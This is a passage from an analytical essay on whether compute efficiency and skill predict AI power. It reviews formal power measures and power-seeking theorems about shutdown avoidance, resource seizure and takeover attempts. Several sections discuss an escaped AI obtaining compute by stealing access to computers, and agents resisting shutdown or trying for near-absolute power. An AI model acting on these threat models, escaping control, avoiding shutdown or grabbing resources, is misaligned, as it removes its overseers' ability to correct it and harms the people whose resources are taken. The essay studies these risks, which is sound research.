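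The arithmetic is correct, but the number of copies depends as much on total compute (C) as on the compute each copy needs (c). If one owner has a hundred times as much compute as another, and its system needs ten times as much per copy, it can still run ten times as many copies. Efficiency therefore predicts who can run more copies only if the owners have similar amounts of compute or differ more in efficiency than in compute.

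It also matters whether we measure efficiency in training or in use, because a system that takes little compute to train may take a lot to run. By the re-fitted scaling law, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with 2.6 times as much training data. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but running each copy would take half as much. A lab that wants many copies might therefore prefer the smaller model, even though it is less efficient to train.

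### Do more copies get more done?

Extra copies are most useful for work that divides easily. A thousand copies can phone a thousand voters, or check a thousand programs for security flaws, in the time one copy takes to do one. METR doesn't count this sort of work as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people or AI systems could do them in parallel. Extra copies help less with a long debugging job, where each fix reveals the next problem.

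Most projects combine work that can be divided among copies with work that has to happen in sequence. Suppose 90% of a project divides perfectly and the other 10% is sequential. A thousand copies will finish it 9.9 times as fast as one copy, and ten thousand 9.99 times as fast. Using a tenfold gain in efficiency to run ten thousand copies instead of a thousand therefore barely speeds up the project.

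Faster copies would help with the sequential part too, if the delays come from thinking. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for courts, factories or voters, even infinitely fast copies could at most halve the total time. This limit seems especially important for gaining influence, which usually depends on what other people do.

Cheaper devices could let a system spread more widely, and the results on accuracy per watt make this plausible. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that computing moved from mainframes to personal computers once personal computers could meet people's needs, well before they matched mainframes in raw performance. But the mainframes' owners didn't gain control of all those personal computers. Similarly, if a million people run an efficient model on their laptops, they will use it for different jobs. The copies add to one agent's influence only if they work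 towards a common goal or if somebody can direct them all.

### Returns on reinvestment

The claim about AI research has the largest potential effect. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the relevant quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI system uses its abilities to get better algorithms, faster computers or more hardware. These improve its abilities, which it can use to make more improvements. He compares this to a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first human-made pile to sustain a reaction, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

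In a simple model of AI improvement, each unit of improvement leads directly to k further units. If k stays at 0.5, an initial improvement of 1 leads to 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2. At 0.9 the total is 10. At 1 or more, the total has no limit. Reinvestment can therefore turn a small lead in efficiency into a big one, but it can do the same for a lead that came from buying more chips.

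On the pessimistic view, one of three that Yudkowsky describes, each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computation, as it does when a chess program searches deeper. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then accomplish only logarithmically more than one, so going from one copy to a million would help as much as going from a million to a trillion. If this were true of research, the argument from copies would mostly fail.

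On a middle view, k is slightly above 1, AI contributes to steady growth of the whole economy, and no single system matters much. On the third view, k is far above 1. Its supporters note that evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more effort for each improvement in our ancestors' brains, and that humans, unlike an AI system, could never reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains.

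Evidence on current systems is limited. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Newsroom America reports that the speed-up might be a factor of two. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it. Even if the doubling were confirmed, we couldn't infer k from it, because research could double in speed and then stay at that speed if each new improvement were harder to find than the last.

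Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that reinvestment also needs hardware. If the most valuable algorithms work only at large scale, a clever system with a small computer can neither test them nor benefit much from them. The economists Trammell and Korinek argue more broadly that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself.

A high k doesn't guarantee that the most efficient agent will pull ahead, either. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that self-improvement leads to a single dominant agent only if self-improvement is the fastest route to better AI. If progress comes faster from many labs working together, a system that improves itself in isolation will fall behind systems that adopt others' discoveries.

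Yudkowsky sets aside agents that would choose not to grow as fast as they can. His k describes an agent's capacity for growth, so it doesn't show how likely the agent is to use that capacity.

### Who controls the saved compute?

C/c is the number of copies the hardware's owner can run, and that owner is usually a company, not the AI system. Suppose engineers cut the compute needed to run a customer-service system to a tenth. The company might run ten times as many copies, keep the same number and spend less, or give the spare chips to a different model. The system becomes much more efficient in all three cases, but more copies of it run only in the first. Even then, the company decides what the copies do, so the extra influence may be entirely the company's.

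This makes efficiency a better predictor of influence for companies and governments than for the AI systems they own. An AI system would need to obtain compute for itself. It could, for example, earn money to rent servers, persuade its owner to expand it, or, as Yudkowsky mentions, steal access to poorly defended computers.

Efficiency could matter a lot to a system that had escaped its owner's control, because it would probably start with little hardware. Suppose it has stolen access to 100 units of compute. A system that needs 1 unit per copy can run 100 copies, while one that needs 120 can't run at all. With a million units, the less efficient system could run 8,333 copies, which might be all it needs.

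## What is power in the formal models, and where does skill enter?

To compare hardware with other sources of influence, such as money, allies or a good location, we need a measure of power that doesn't depend on where the power comes from. The best-known measures score an agent's position and mostly leave out how well the agent would use it.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a Markov decision process, a goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a reward. For each goal, the best possible policy starting from state s has some value V*(s). POWER averages this value over a distribution of reward functions, with two adjustments:

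POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over the distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it gets whatever it does. The weights on later rewards (γ, γ², γ³, …) add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

Suppose the courier robot can't leave the shop once it gets there, and each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that is off stays off, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. From the depot, the robot can stay put, switch itself off or head for the shop. If γ is close to 1, the time on the road hardly matters, and the best policy ends up in whichever of three states, depot, off or shop, has the highest reward. The highest of three draws averages 3/4. In general, the highest of n draws averages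 n/(n + 1), because the draws split the interval into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and only one gap lies above the highest draw.

The shop's POWER is only 1/2, since the robot has no choices left there. Driving to the shop was still the right plan with the original rewards and γ = 0.9. Agents often have to give up power in this way to get what they want.

POWER also depends on the chosen distribution over reward functions. If every reward function in it rewarded only the off state, that state would have the highest possible POWER and the shop would have none. If two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, so moves that a patient agent can easily undo change its POWER little.

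### Empowerment

Empowerment leaves goals out entirely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings. Channel capacity is a term from communications engineering for the most information a noisy line can carry. Here the agent's actions are the message, and its own sensors receive it:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

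A is the action or sequence of actions, S is the later reading, and I is mutual information. The maximum is over all probability distributions over A. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The robot at the depot can reach three states in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, compared with zero when it is off.

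Because empowerment doesn't refer to goals, it includes control over things the agent has no interest in. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe an assistant that can set up a person's controls in two ways. In the first, she can flip any of seven useless switches but can't reach any of her four possible goals. In the second, the switches are frozen and she can reach any of the goals. Over three steps, the first setup gives her 9 bits of empowerment and the second 3.7, so an assistant that maximised her empowerment would choose the first.

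This example is deliberately extreme. In simulations of 50,000 random states where every outcome was a possible goal, empowerment and the ability to attain goals mostly agreed, but they ranked about one in five pairs of states in opposite orders.

Turner and colleagues also object that measuring empowerment requires choosing how many steps ahead to look. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even. In another, two states have equal empowerment however many steps are chosen, although only one lets the agent choose an early state and a late state independently. They suggest that measuring control over the whole path might fix this, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version does measure the whole path.

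### Comparing positions without a number

Tarsney compares positions by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. For example, if an empty plot of land will become a park, a library or a car park, a lottery assigns a probability to each. An agent can choose between strategies at random, so it can also get any mixture of the lotteries its position offers.

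In Tarsney's simplest relation, inclusion, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. For example, a councillor who can secure either the park or the library has more power than one who can secure only the park.

Interiority requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose one resident has to accept a draw that gives each of three outcomes a 1/3 chance, while another can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. The second resident can always do better than the draw unless she is indifferent between all three outcomes. The two councillors don't meet the interiority condition, because having the option of a library doesn't help somebody who most wants a park.

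Permuted inclusion allows us to relabel the outcomes before comparing. Suppose one councillor can secure the park or the library, and another can secure only the car park. Neither has all of the other's lotteries. But if we swap the labels "park" and "car park" in the second councillor's set, it fits inside the first councillor's, so the first has more power in this sense. This is useful when we don't know what the agents want and have no reason to treat any outcome as special. (A fourth relation combines relabelling with interiority.)

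Many pairs of positions remain unranked. With a swimming pool as a fourth possible outcome, one position might let an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. A second might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that hates the car park and likes everything else equally would prefer the first position, where it can be sure to avoid the car park. An agent that cares only about getting the pool would prefer the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

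Averaging over goals, as POWER does, gives each position a number. With independent uniform rewards, both positions score exactly 0.6. But a slightly different distribution of goals could put either one ahead, so the number partly depends on an assumption about what agents want.

### Is it trivial that power is useful?

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that some definitions make power useful by definition. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then more of it is obviously worth having. But free birthday candles are also worth having, and that doesn't imply that superintelligent machines will collect them.

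Tarsney replies that his definitions, unlike Gallow's, don't refer to an agent's particular ends. He grants that his first results are elementary, but gives two reasons why they still matter. One is that they imply an agent would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to improve its position in the sense of interiority, unless it didn't care about any of the outcomes.

The other reason is that the definitions cover several goals that people usually list separately. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing, so survival doesn't remove any of its options. An agent can also ignore anything it learns, so free information never removes a lottery and may add some. Tarsney counts cognitive self-improvement as gaining information if it lets an agent extract more from the evidence it already has, so on this account becoming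 more skilled is itself a way to gain power.

This seems a good answer to the charge of triviality, but it applies mainly to gains that require little or no sacrifice. Tarsney accepts that real options usually involve trade-offs, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank them. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money.

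Gallow thinks that if power just means having more options, it is not clear that power is useful. More options take more effort to consider, and having more of them than other people may cause resentment. The amount of effort depends on how efficiently the agent thinks.

### The best policy and the agent's own

V*(s) is the value of the best policy, whether or not the agent could find it. POWER therefore gives every agent in a given position the same score. If a beginner takes over a chess champion's game against the same opponent, POWER doesn't change. Empowerment doesn't change either, because it uses the most informative way of choosing actions instead of the agent's own. Tarsney's sets of lotteries likewise include strategies the agent would never think of. Better judgment about which action to take can't raise any of these scores, though a stronger body or a better tool can by adding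 new actions.

Turner and colleagues recognise that this can give odd results. One possible policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version of POWER for agents that don't act optimally. It replaces the best policy for each goal with, informally, "the best policy which the agent knows about".

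Their example has an enormous number of possible actions, which we can picture as buttons. From the starting point, half the buttons lead to a left room and half to a right room. In the left room, half the buttons lead to end state 1 and half to end state 2. In the right room, a single button leads to state 3, another single button leads to state 4, and all the rest lead to state 5. With independent uniform rewards and a very patient agent, this second version of POWER comes to:

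| What the agent knows | Start | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare buttons | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The agent gains power by learning, even if it never leaves the starting point. Learning about the rare buttons also changes which room gives it more power, from the left to the right. So we can't always rank two positions by power first and adjust for skill afterwards.

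Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, include skill in their measure of human power. For each goal a person might have, they use a model of her behaviour to estimate her chance of attaining it, with a discount for delay. They raise each chance to a power (they suggest squaring it, which favours reliable success), add the results and take the logarithm. Ignoring the discount, someone who can attain any of four outcomes with certainty has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If her mistakes mean she attains each one only half the time she tries, she has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, the same as someone with a single certain outcome. Her empowerment would be 2 bits in both cases, because her mistakes don't change which outcomes the available actions can produce.

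False beliefs can have the same effect as poor skill. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. Suppose somebody secretly swaps the wires on a panel with two buttons. Both kinds of empowerment stay the same, since each button still does something and the user still expects it to. But if one button used to give her what she wanted 90% of the time and the other never did, she may now press the same button and never get it. A user who learned quickly would notice the swap after a few presses, so sample efficiency could restore her power without any change in her position.

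Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure "effective empowerment", or how much information an agent's actions carry about later states when it follows its own policy. They tested language models on text puzzles, web browsing and tool use, and found that effective empowerment correlated strongly with average task performance. When they made the puzzles harder by adding boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell further below the theoretical maximum, and rewards fell too.

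Effective empowerment therefore reflects skill to some extent, but an agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores zero, even if that action is perfect, because observers learn nothing new from seeing it. In the puzzles, a good agent's actions varied because the goals changed from run to run. An agent with one fixed goal could be highly capable and still score very low.

### Options multiplied by skill

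A small model shows how position and skill combine. Suppose a state leads directly to n end states with independent uniform rewards, so its POWER is n/(n + 1). An agent picks the best end state with probability q and otherwise chooses at random, which earns 1/2 on average. Its expected score is

q × n/(n + 1) + (1 − q)/2

We can rewrite this as

1/2 + q × (n − 1)/(2(n + 1))

The 1/2 is what the agent would get by chance. Anything above that is the agent's skill multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of options and is zero when there is only one. The agent therefore needs both skill and more than one option to do better than chance.

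| Options | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

An agent with q = 0.5 and nine options scores 0.70, which beats a perfect agent with two options (0.67). But an agent's score stays below (1 + q)/2 however many options it has, so an agent with a q of 1/3 or less can never match the perfect agent with two options.

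Skill also affects how much an agent gains from a better position. Moving from two options to nine adds 0.23 to a perfect agent's expected score, half as much if q is 0.5, and nothing if the agent chooses at random. If agents know how skilled they are, the more skilled ones have reason to give up more for a better position, so skill might raise the tendency to seek power as well as the capacity to gain it. These gains are averages over goals, and some goals give an agent no reason to move. If the nine options include the original two, a perfect agent's favourite is one of those two for two-ninths of goals, and it then gains nothing by moving.

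An intelligence measure that captures only q will rank agents correctly if they are in the same position and have at least two options, but it can fail when their positions differ. Suppose every agent in a group has a q between 0.5 and 0.6, but some have two options and others have nine. Those with two will score between 0.58 and 0.60, and those with nine between 0.70 and 0.74. We could predict almost nothing about who does best in this group from q, though we could predict nearly everything if the agents had similar positions and very different skills.

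The ratio of q to compute, like other efficiency ratios, can rank agents wrongly even when their positions are equal, because an agent with a low q comes first if it uses little enough compute.

Empowerment per joule, the ratio Djordjevic discusses, has a different problem, because it divides a score for the agent's position by energy and leaves out skill. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), who proposed the ratio in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, don't intend it to rate a particular controller. They also recommend reporting the empowerment available at each energy budget rather than the ratio, which can depend heavily on how one treats actions that use almost no energy.

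Efficiency does matter in this model if thinking uses up something the agent values, as in Gallow's point about long menus. Suppose an agent always picks the best option it has examined, but examining each one lowers its score by 0.04. If it decides in advance how many to examine, it should stop at four, for a net score of 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64. An agent that loses only 0.01 per option should examine nine, for a net score of 0.81. With two options available, their scores would be 0.59 and 0.65. The more efficient agent's lead is about 0.06 with two options and 0.17 with nine, so efficiency helps an agent more when it already has plenty of options.

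## Which agents do the power-seeking theorems cover?

A position can offer great power even if no agent wants to be in it. The main reason to expect agents to want power is instrumental convergence, the idea that if some means serve most final goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Their examples of such means include survival, resources, better reasoning and keeping one's current goals. For instance, a robot can't fetch coffee or tea if it has been destroyed, so either goal gives it a reason to survive.

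Bostrom and Omohundro were writing about highly capable agents. Several theorems now support versions of their claim about power-seeking, and the theorems' assumptions show how intelligent an agent must be for the argument to apply.

### Counting goals at the depot

Turner and colleagues count the goals that favour each choice. Take the very patient courier robot again, which cares only about whether it ends up off, at the depot or in the shop. Suppose one of these gives a reward of 10 per step, another 5 and the third 0. There are six ways to assign the rewards:

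| Off | Depot | Shop | Best place to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Depot |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Depot |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Shop |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Shop |

A set of reshuffled rewards like this is called an orbit. In this orbit, two versions favour switching off and four favour staying on.

Any three different numbers would give the same split. If being off has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the depot's makes the depot best, and swapping it with the shop's makes the shop best. Each version in which switching off is best therefore produces two in which staying on is best, and these pairs never overlap.

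Turner and colleagues' proof used a single swap, so it showed only that the larger branch is better for at least as many versions of a reward function as the smaller one. They conjectured that a branch with 500 times as many options would be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

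The argument needs symmetry, which means that the larger branch must contain a copy of the smaller one. After some relabelling, it must offer everything the smaller branch does. Suppose the robot breaks down on one trip to the shop in ten and stays in a ditch permanently, with no reward. If being off gives 10, the shop 9.5 and the depot 0, the robot should switch off. If we swap the rewards for the shop and for being off, the trip is worth 9 on average and being off is worth 9.5, so the robot should still switch off. Turner and colleagues accept that irregular randomness of this kind can make their condition hard to meet.

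Farsightedness matters too. Suppose a robot can either switch off or enter a corridor that leads to nine rooms, and it can stay in any of them for good. A very patient robot will switch off only if being off has a higher reward than every room, which is true in one out of ten reshufflings of the rewards. A robot with a discount rate γ of 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares being off with being in the corridor and switches off in half of the reshufflings.

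The symmetry condition is easier to meet for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, because only the states they could stay in or cycle through forever matter. Pac-Man meets the condition for such agents. A player who hits a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a survivor can still reach thousands of other endings. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

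However, Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking more POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average over reward functions, so large gains for a few can outweigh small losses for many.

### Agents that don't optimise

So far the robot has always picked the best option. Turner and Tadepalli replace this assumption with a weaker one, retargetability. A decision procedure here takes a parameter, such as a list of rewards, and gives a probability for each outcome. It is retargetable from switching off to staying on if, whenever it favours switching off, n different reshufflings of the parameter would make it favour staying on. Reshuffling different parameters must also never give the same result, so that no parameter setting is counted twice. At least n times as many parameter settings then favour staying on as favour switching off.

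Many bad decision-makers meet this condition. The table shows how likely four kinds of robot are to stay on, given the rewards above. The maximiser picks the best outcome and the minimiser picks the worst. The noisy chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so it usually picks the best outcome but sometimes picks a worse one. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

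| Reward for being off | Maximiser | Minimiser | Noisy chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Average | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The averages must be equal because none of these robots' choices depend on what the outcomes are called. Over the six reshufflings, each of the three outcomes therefore gets a third of the total probability, and two of the three involve staying on. A robot that ignored the rewards and picked an outcome at random would also stay on two-thirds of the time. Any sensible intelligence measure would score the maximiser far above the minimiser, but that gap does not correspond to any difference in how often they stay on across these goals.

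A procedure that isn't retargetable can behave differently. For example, a program that switches itself off at six o'clock whatever its rewards will never stay on later, however capable it is.

### Choosing a destination and getting there

Turner and Tadepalli give examples of agents that need little skill at choosing, but they assume that each agent can bring about whatever it chooses. They point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. Suppose a robot can avoid shutdown only by making five correct moves in a row, with two options each time. If it moves at random, it has a 1 in 32 chance of staying on. If it instead picks at random from three outcomes, two of which keep it on, and knows how to reach each one, its chance is two in three.

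Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room. No choice of rewards can make it leave, so it isn't retargetable towards the rest of the temple. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and that the first room has a key and one of the others has a sword. If the algorithm stays in the first room because the key is worth more, it will go to the sword instead when the two values are swapped.

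They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because such algorithms can reach more kinds of outcomes. The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* claims that convergence becomes stronger as agents get better at achieving their goals. Its example is that two strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem the same way.

I think this is right about finding the route to power. But once an agent can reliably reach every outcome, further skill doesn't change the number it can reach. What matters is whether the algorithm can get out of the first room with the training it actually receives, which depends on raw capability. An algorithm that needs a billion attempts to find the exit is just as retargetable afterwards as one that needs ten.

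### Goals that survive training

Developers try to train AI systems to have good goals, rather than choosing goals by shuffling rewards. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what happens when training rules out many goals but not all.

Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end fit this training equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

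Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal at random from all those consistent with its training. They then place it in a new situation, where it can't return to any state it saw in training, and let it choose whether to shut down. Its behaviour in training doesn't limit the rewards for these new states, so we can reshuffle them as before. The agent gets the shutdown reward only once, but it can revisit some other states repeatedly. If the discounted number of visits to such a state exceeds 1, swapping its reward with shutdown's turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals consistent with training favour avoiding shutdown.

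The number n depends on the discount rate, even when the agents compared are equally clever. Suppose an agent can walk down a long corridor with one room at each step and settle in any room. The room k steps away then has a discounted visit count of γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5, only the nearest room has a count above 1, so the theorem's guarantee covers just half of the goals. At γ = 0.9, 22 rooms qualify and the guarantee covers about 96% of goals. At γ = 0.99, 459 rooms qualify and it covers 99.8%.

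The weakest assumption is that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the compatible set. Such a goal would give unrelated rewards to almost every new state, but the CoinRun agent's goal was simple. If training favours simple goals, the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown could be much higher or lower than n/(n + 1), since "keep running" and "stop when the level ends" are both simple.

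### A neighbour's energy

The robot in these examples keeps its options open but doesn't take anything from anyone. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) studies an agent that can take resources. Its model divides the universe into regions. The agent's actions in each region can consume or produce resources, and it can use resources gained in one region to act in another. The agent cares only about the final state of each region.

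In their toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which has 300 zeros, and doesn't care about a neighbour's region. Using only its own region, the best it can do is burn 150 bits and turn the other 150 into 1s. If the neighbour's region also has 300 bits, the agent can burn those instead and turn all 300 of its own bits into 1s, so its best strategy is to burn the neighbour's entire region.

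A little concern for the neighbour wouldn't change this. One of their theorems shows that the agent will still take the resources if it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose, by its own standards, in the neighbour's region. Here the gain is 150, so the neighbour is safe only if the agent cares enough about that region that it could lose at least 150 there.

The agent will trade with its neighbours only while trade gains it more than force would. An agent that is weaker than its neighbours has more to gain from trade, so capability affects whether it cooperates. However, Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume the agent finds the best possible strategy, and they say their model can't show when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave like this.

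### Looking for efficiency

The four theorems rely on different things:

| Source | Agent | Farsightedness | Options and symmetry | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Picks the best policy | Any γ if the branches match closely; otherwise long-run average reward | The larger branch contains a copy of the smaller | All reshufflings of any rewards |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Any retargetable procedure | No separate condition | n copies of the smaller set | All reshufflings of the parameter |
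| Krakovna and Kramar | Picks the best policy for the goal it learned | High γ | n states it can keep revisiting | Random, among those that fit the training |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Picks the best strategy | Only the final state counts | Resources that are useful elsewhere | Little concern for the region with the resources |

No resource-efficiency measure appears in the table. None of the theorems depends on the length of the agent's program, the experience it needed or the compute it uses. If training favours simple goals, Kolmogorov complexity might affect which goals are likely, but that would be the goal's complexity, not the agent's. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent has a stock of resources, but its score depends on what it achieves, not on how little it uses.

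We can add efficiency to the Bit Universe by letting one unit of energy change two bits instead of one. The efficient agent can get 200 ones from its own region by burning 100 bits, so raiding the neighbour adds 100 ones, compared with 150 for the inefficient agent. But if the neighbour has just 30 bits, the raid adds 20 ones for the efficient agent and 15 for the inefficient one. Efficiency can therefore weaken or strengthen the motive to take resources, depending on how much there is to take.

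### What do the counts prove?

In his 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world. Thorstad thinks the theorems fall far short of supporting this prediction. He thinks they would have to establish what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity.

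Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Even if both are true, the theorems about shutdown don't establish the catastrophic claim that the agent will try to disempower people. They may explain why an agent already trying to do so would resist being switched off, but not why it would want to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at others' expense. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country seeking power won't necessarily wipe out its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

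This objection has less force against Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose theorems are about taking resources. But they get their result by assuming that the agent cares little about what it destroys, and Thorstad disputes that assumption.

Thorstad's Dreamland example is a stronger challenge to the counting itself. It replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. A patient courier robot choosing among eight kinds of sleep, the depot and the shop would go to sleep under 80% of the reshufflings.

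If we accept this result, the danger is easy to fix. Replying that a sensible agent would value all eight kinds of sleep about equally means giving up the assumption that every reshuffling counts the same. I find this argument persuasive. The proofs are valid, but we can't treat a share of reshufflings as a probability unless we have some reason to think an agent's goals could vary that way.

Thorstad argues that agents often couldn't easily have had the reshuffled versions of their goals. If he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list makes most of the reshuffled goals criminal without making him any more dangerous.

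Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They note that designers usually try to specify good rewards but may find it hard to choose ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney considers agents with an intrinsic dislike of seeking power and suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, such a dislike is no more likely than an equally strong liking. But we know something about trained agents, and training could make the dislike much more common than the liking, or the reverse.

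### When power has a price

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are random. He finds that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but doubts that disempowering people would keep them open, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

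Even a real bias towards more options may be too weak to survive a modest cost. Suppose an agent can accept a single outcome for free, or pay a cost c to choose the best of n others, where the value of each outcome is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The share of goals for which paying is worthwhile is

(1 − c) − (1 − c^(n+1))/(n + 1)

| Cost | 2 options | 9 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 90% |
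| 0.1 | 57% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 40% |

With two options, a cost of 0.2 is enough to turn the majority against the larger branch.

Efficiency could affect the tendency to seek power here. If a more efficient agent can reach the larger branch with half the effort, the penalty for going there might fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and the share of goals that favour going there would rise from 47% to 57%. This works only if the effort uses up something the agent itself cares about. An AI system that doesn't care how much electricity it uses won't be more inclined to seek power because it uses less.

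### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney's results show how much we can predict about an agent when we know almost nothing about its goals. He studies a "random agent", which maximises expected utility and whose utilities come from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other. The distribution also can't rule out any region of possible goals or make the agent indifferent to everything.

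If one position adds to another's lotteries in every direction, a random agent is practically certain to choose it. If it adds only some lotteries, a random agent that settles ties at random is more likely than not to choose it. Even this weaker result can fail when the comparison requires relabelling outcomes. Suppose one position gives a 1/2 chance of a park, 1/3 of a library and 1/6 of a car park. Another has the same chance of a car park but lets the agent choose between a 1/2 and a 2/3 chance of the library, with the park getting the rest. If we swap the labels "park" and "library" in the first position, its lottery becomes one of the two that the second offers. But an agent that prefers the park will choose the first position and one that prefers the library will choose the second, so the odds are even.

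Many pairs of positions have no ranking, such as the two over the swimming pool. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could predict the choices of random agents in general. To predict those choices, we would also need to know whether an agent mostly wants to avoid a few terrible outcomes or to secure a few excellent ones.

The problem largely disappears near the top of the scale. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever outcomes it prefers. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. We can therefore say much more about an agent with a good chance of getting such power than about one choosing between, say, money and free time.

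Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would take the risk if its chance of success were small. In a simple model, success gives the agent its best possible outcome, worth 1, and failure gives its worst, worth 0. If it doesn't try, it gets something in between, worth u. An agent whose chance of success is p should try if p is greater than u. If u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across possible goals, the share of goals that favour an attempt is p, so it is 1% for an agent with a 1% chance of success and 90% for one with a 90% chance.

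Capability, which made no difference to the average robot's choice at the depot, now matters a great deal, because a more capable agent has better opportunities. An increase in its ability to take power can make it more likely to try, even if its goals stay the same. The relevant ability is raw capability, so a very efficient agent on a stolen laptop may have less reason to try than a wasteful one that runs a country's data centres. (Strictly, the decision depends on the agent's own estimate of p, so one that overrates its chances may try when it shouldn't.)

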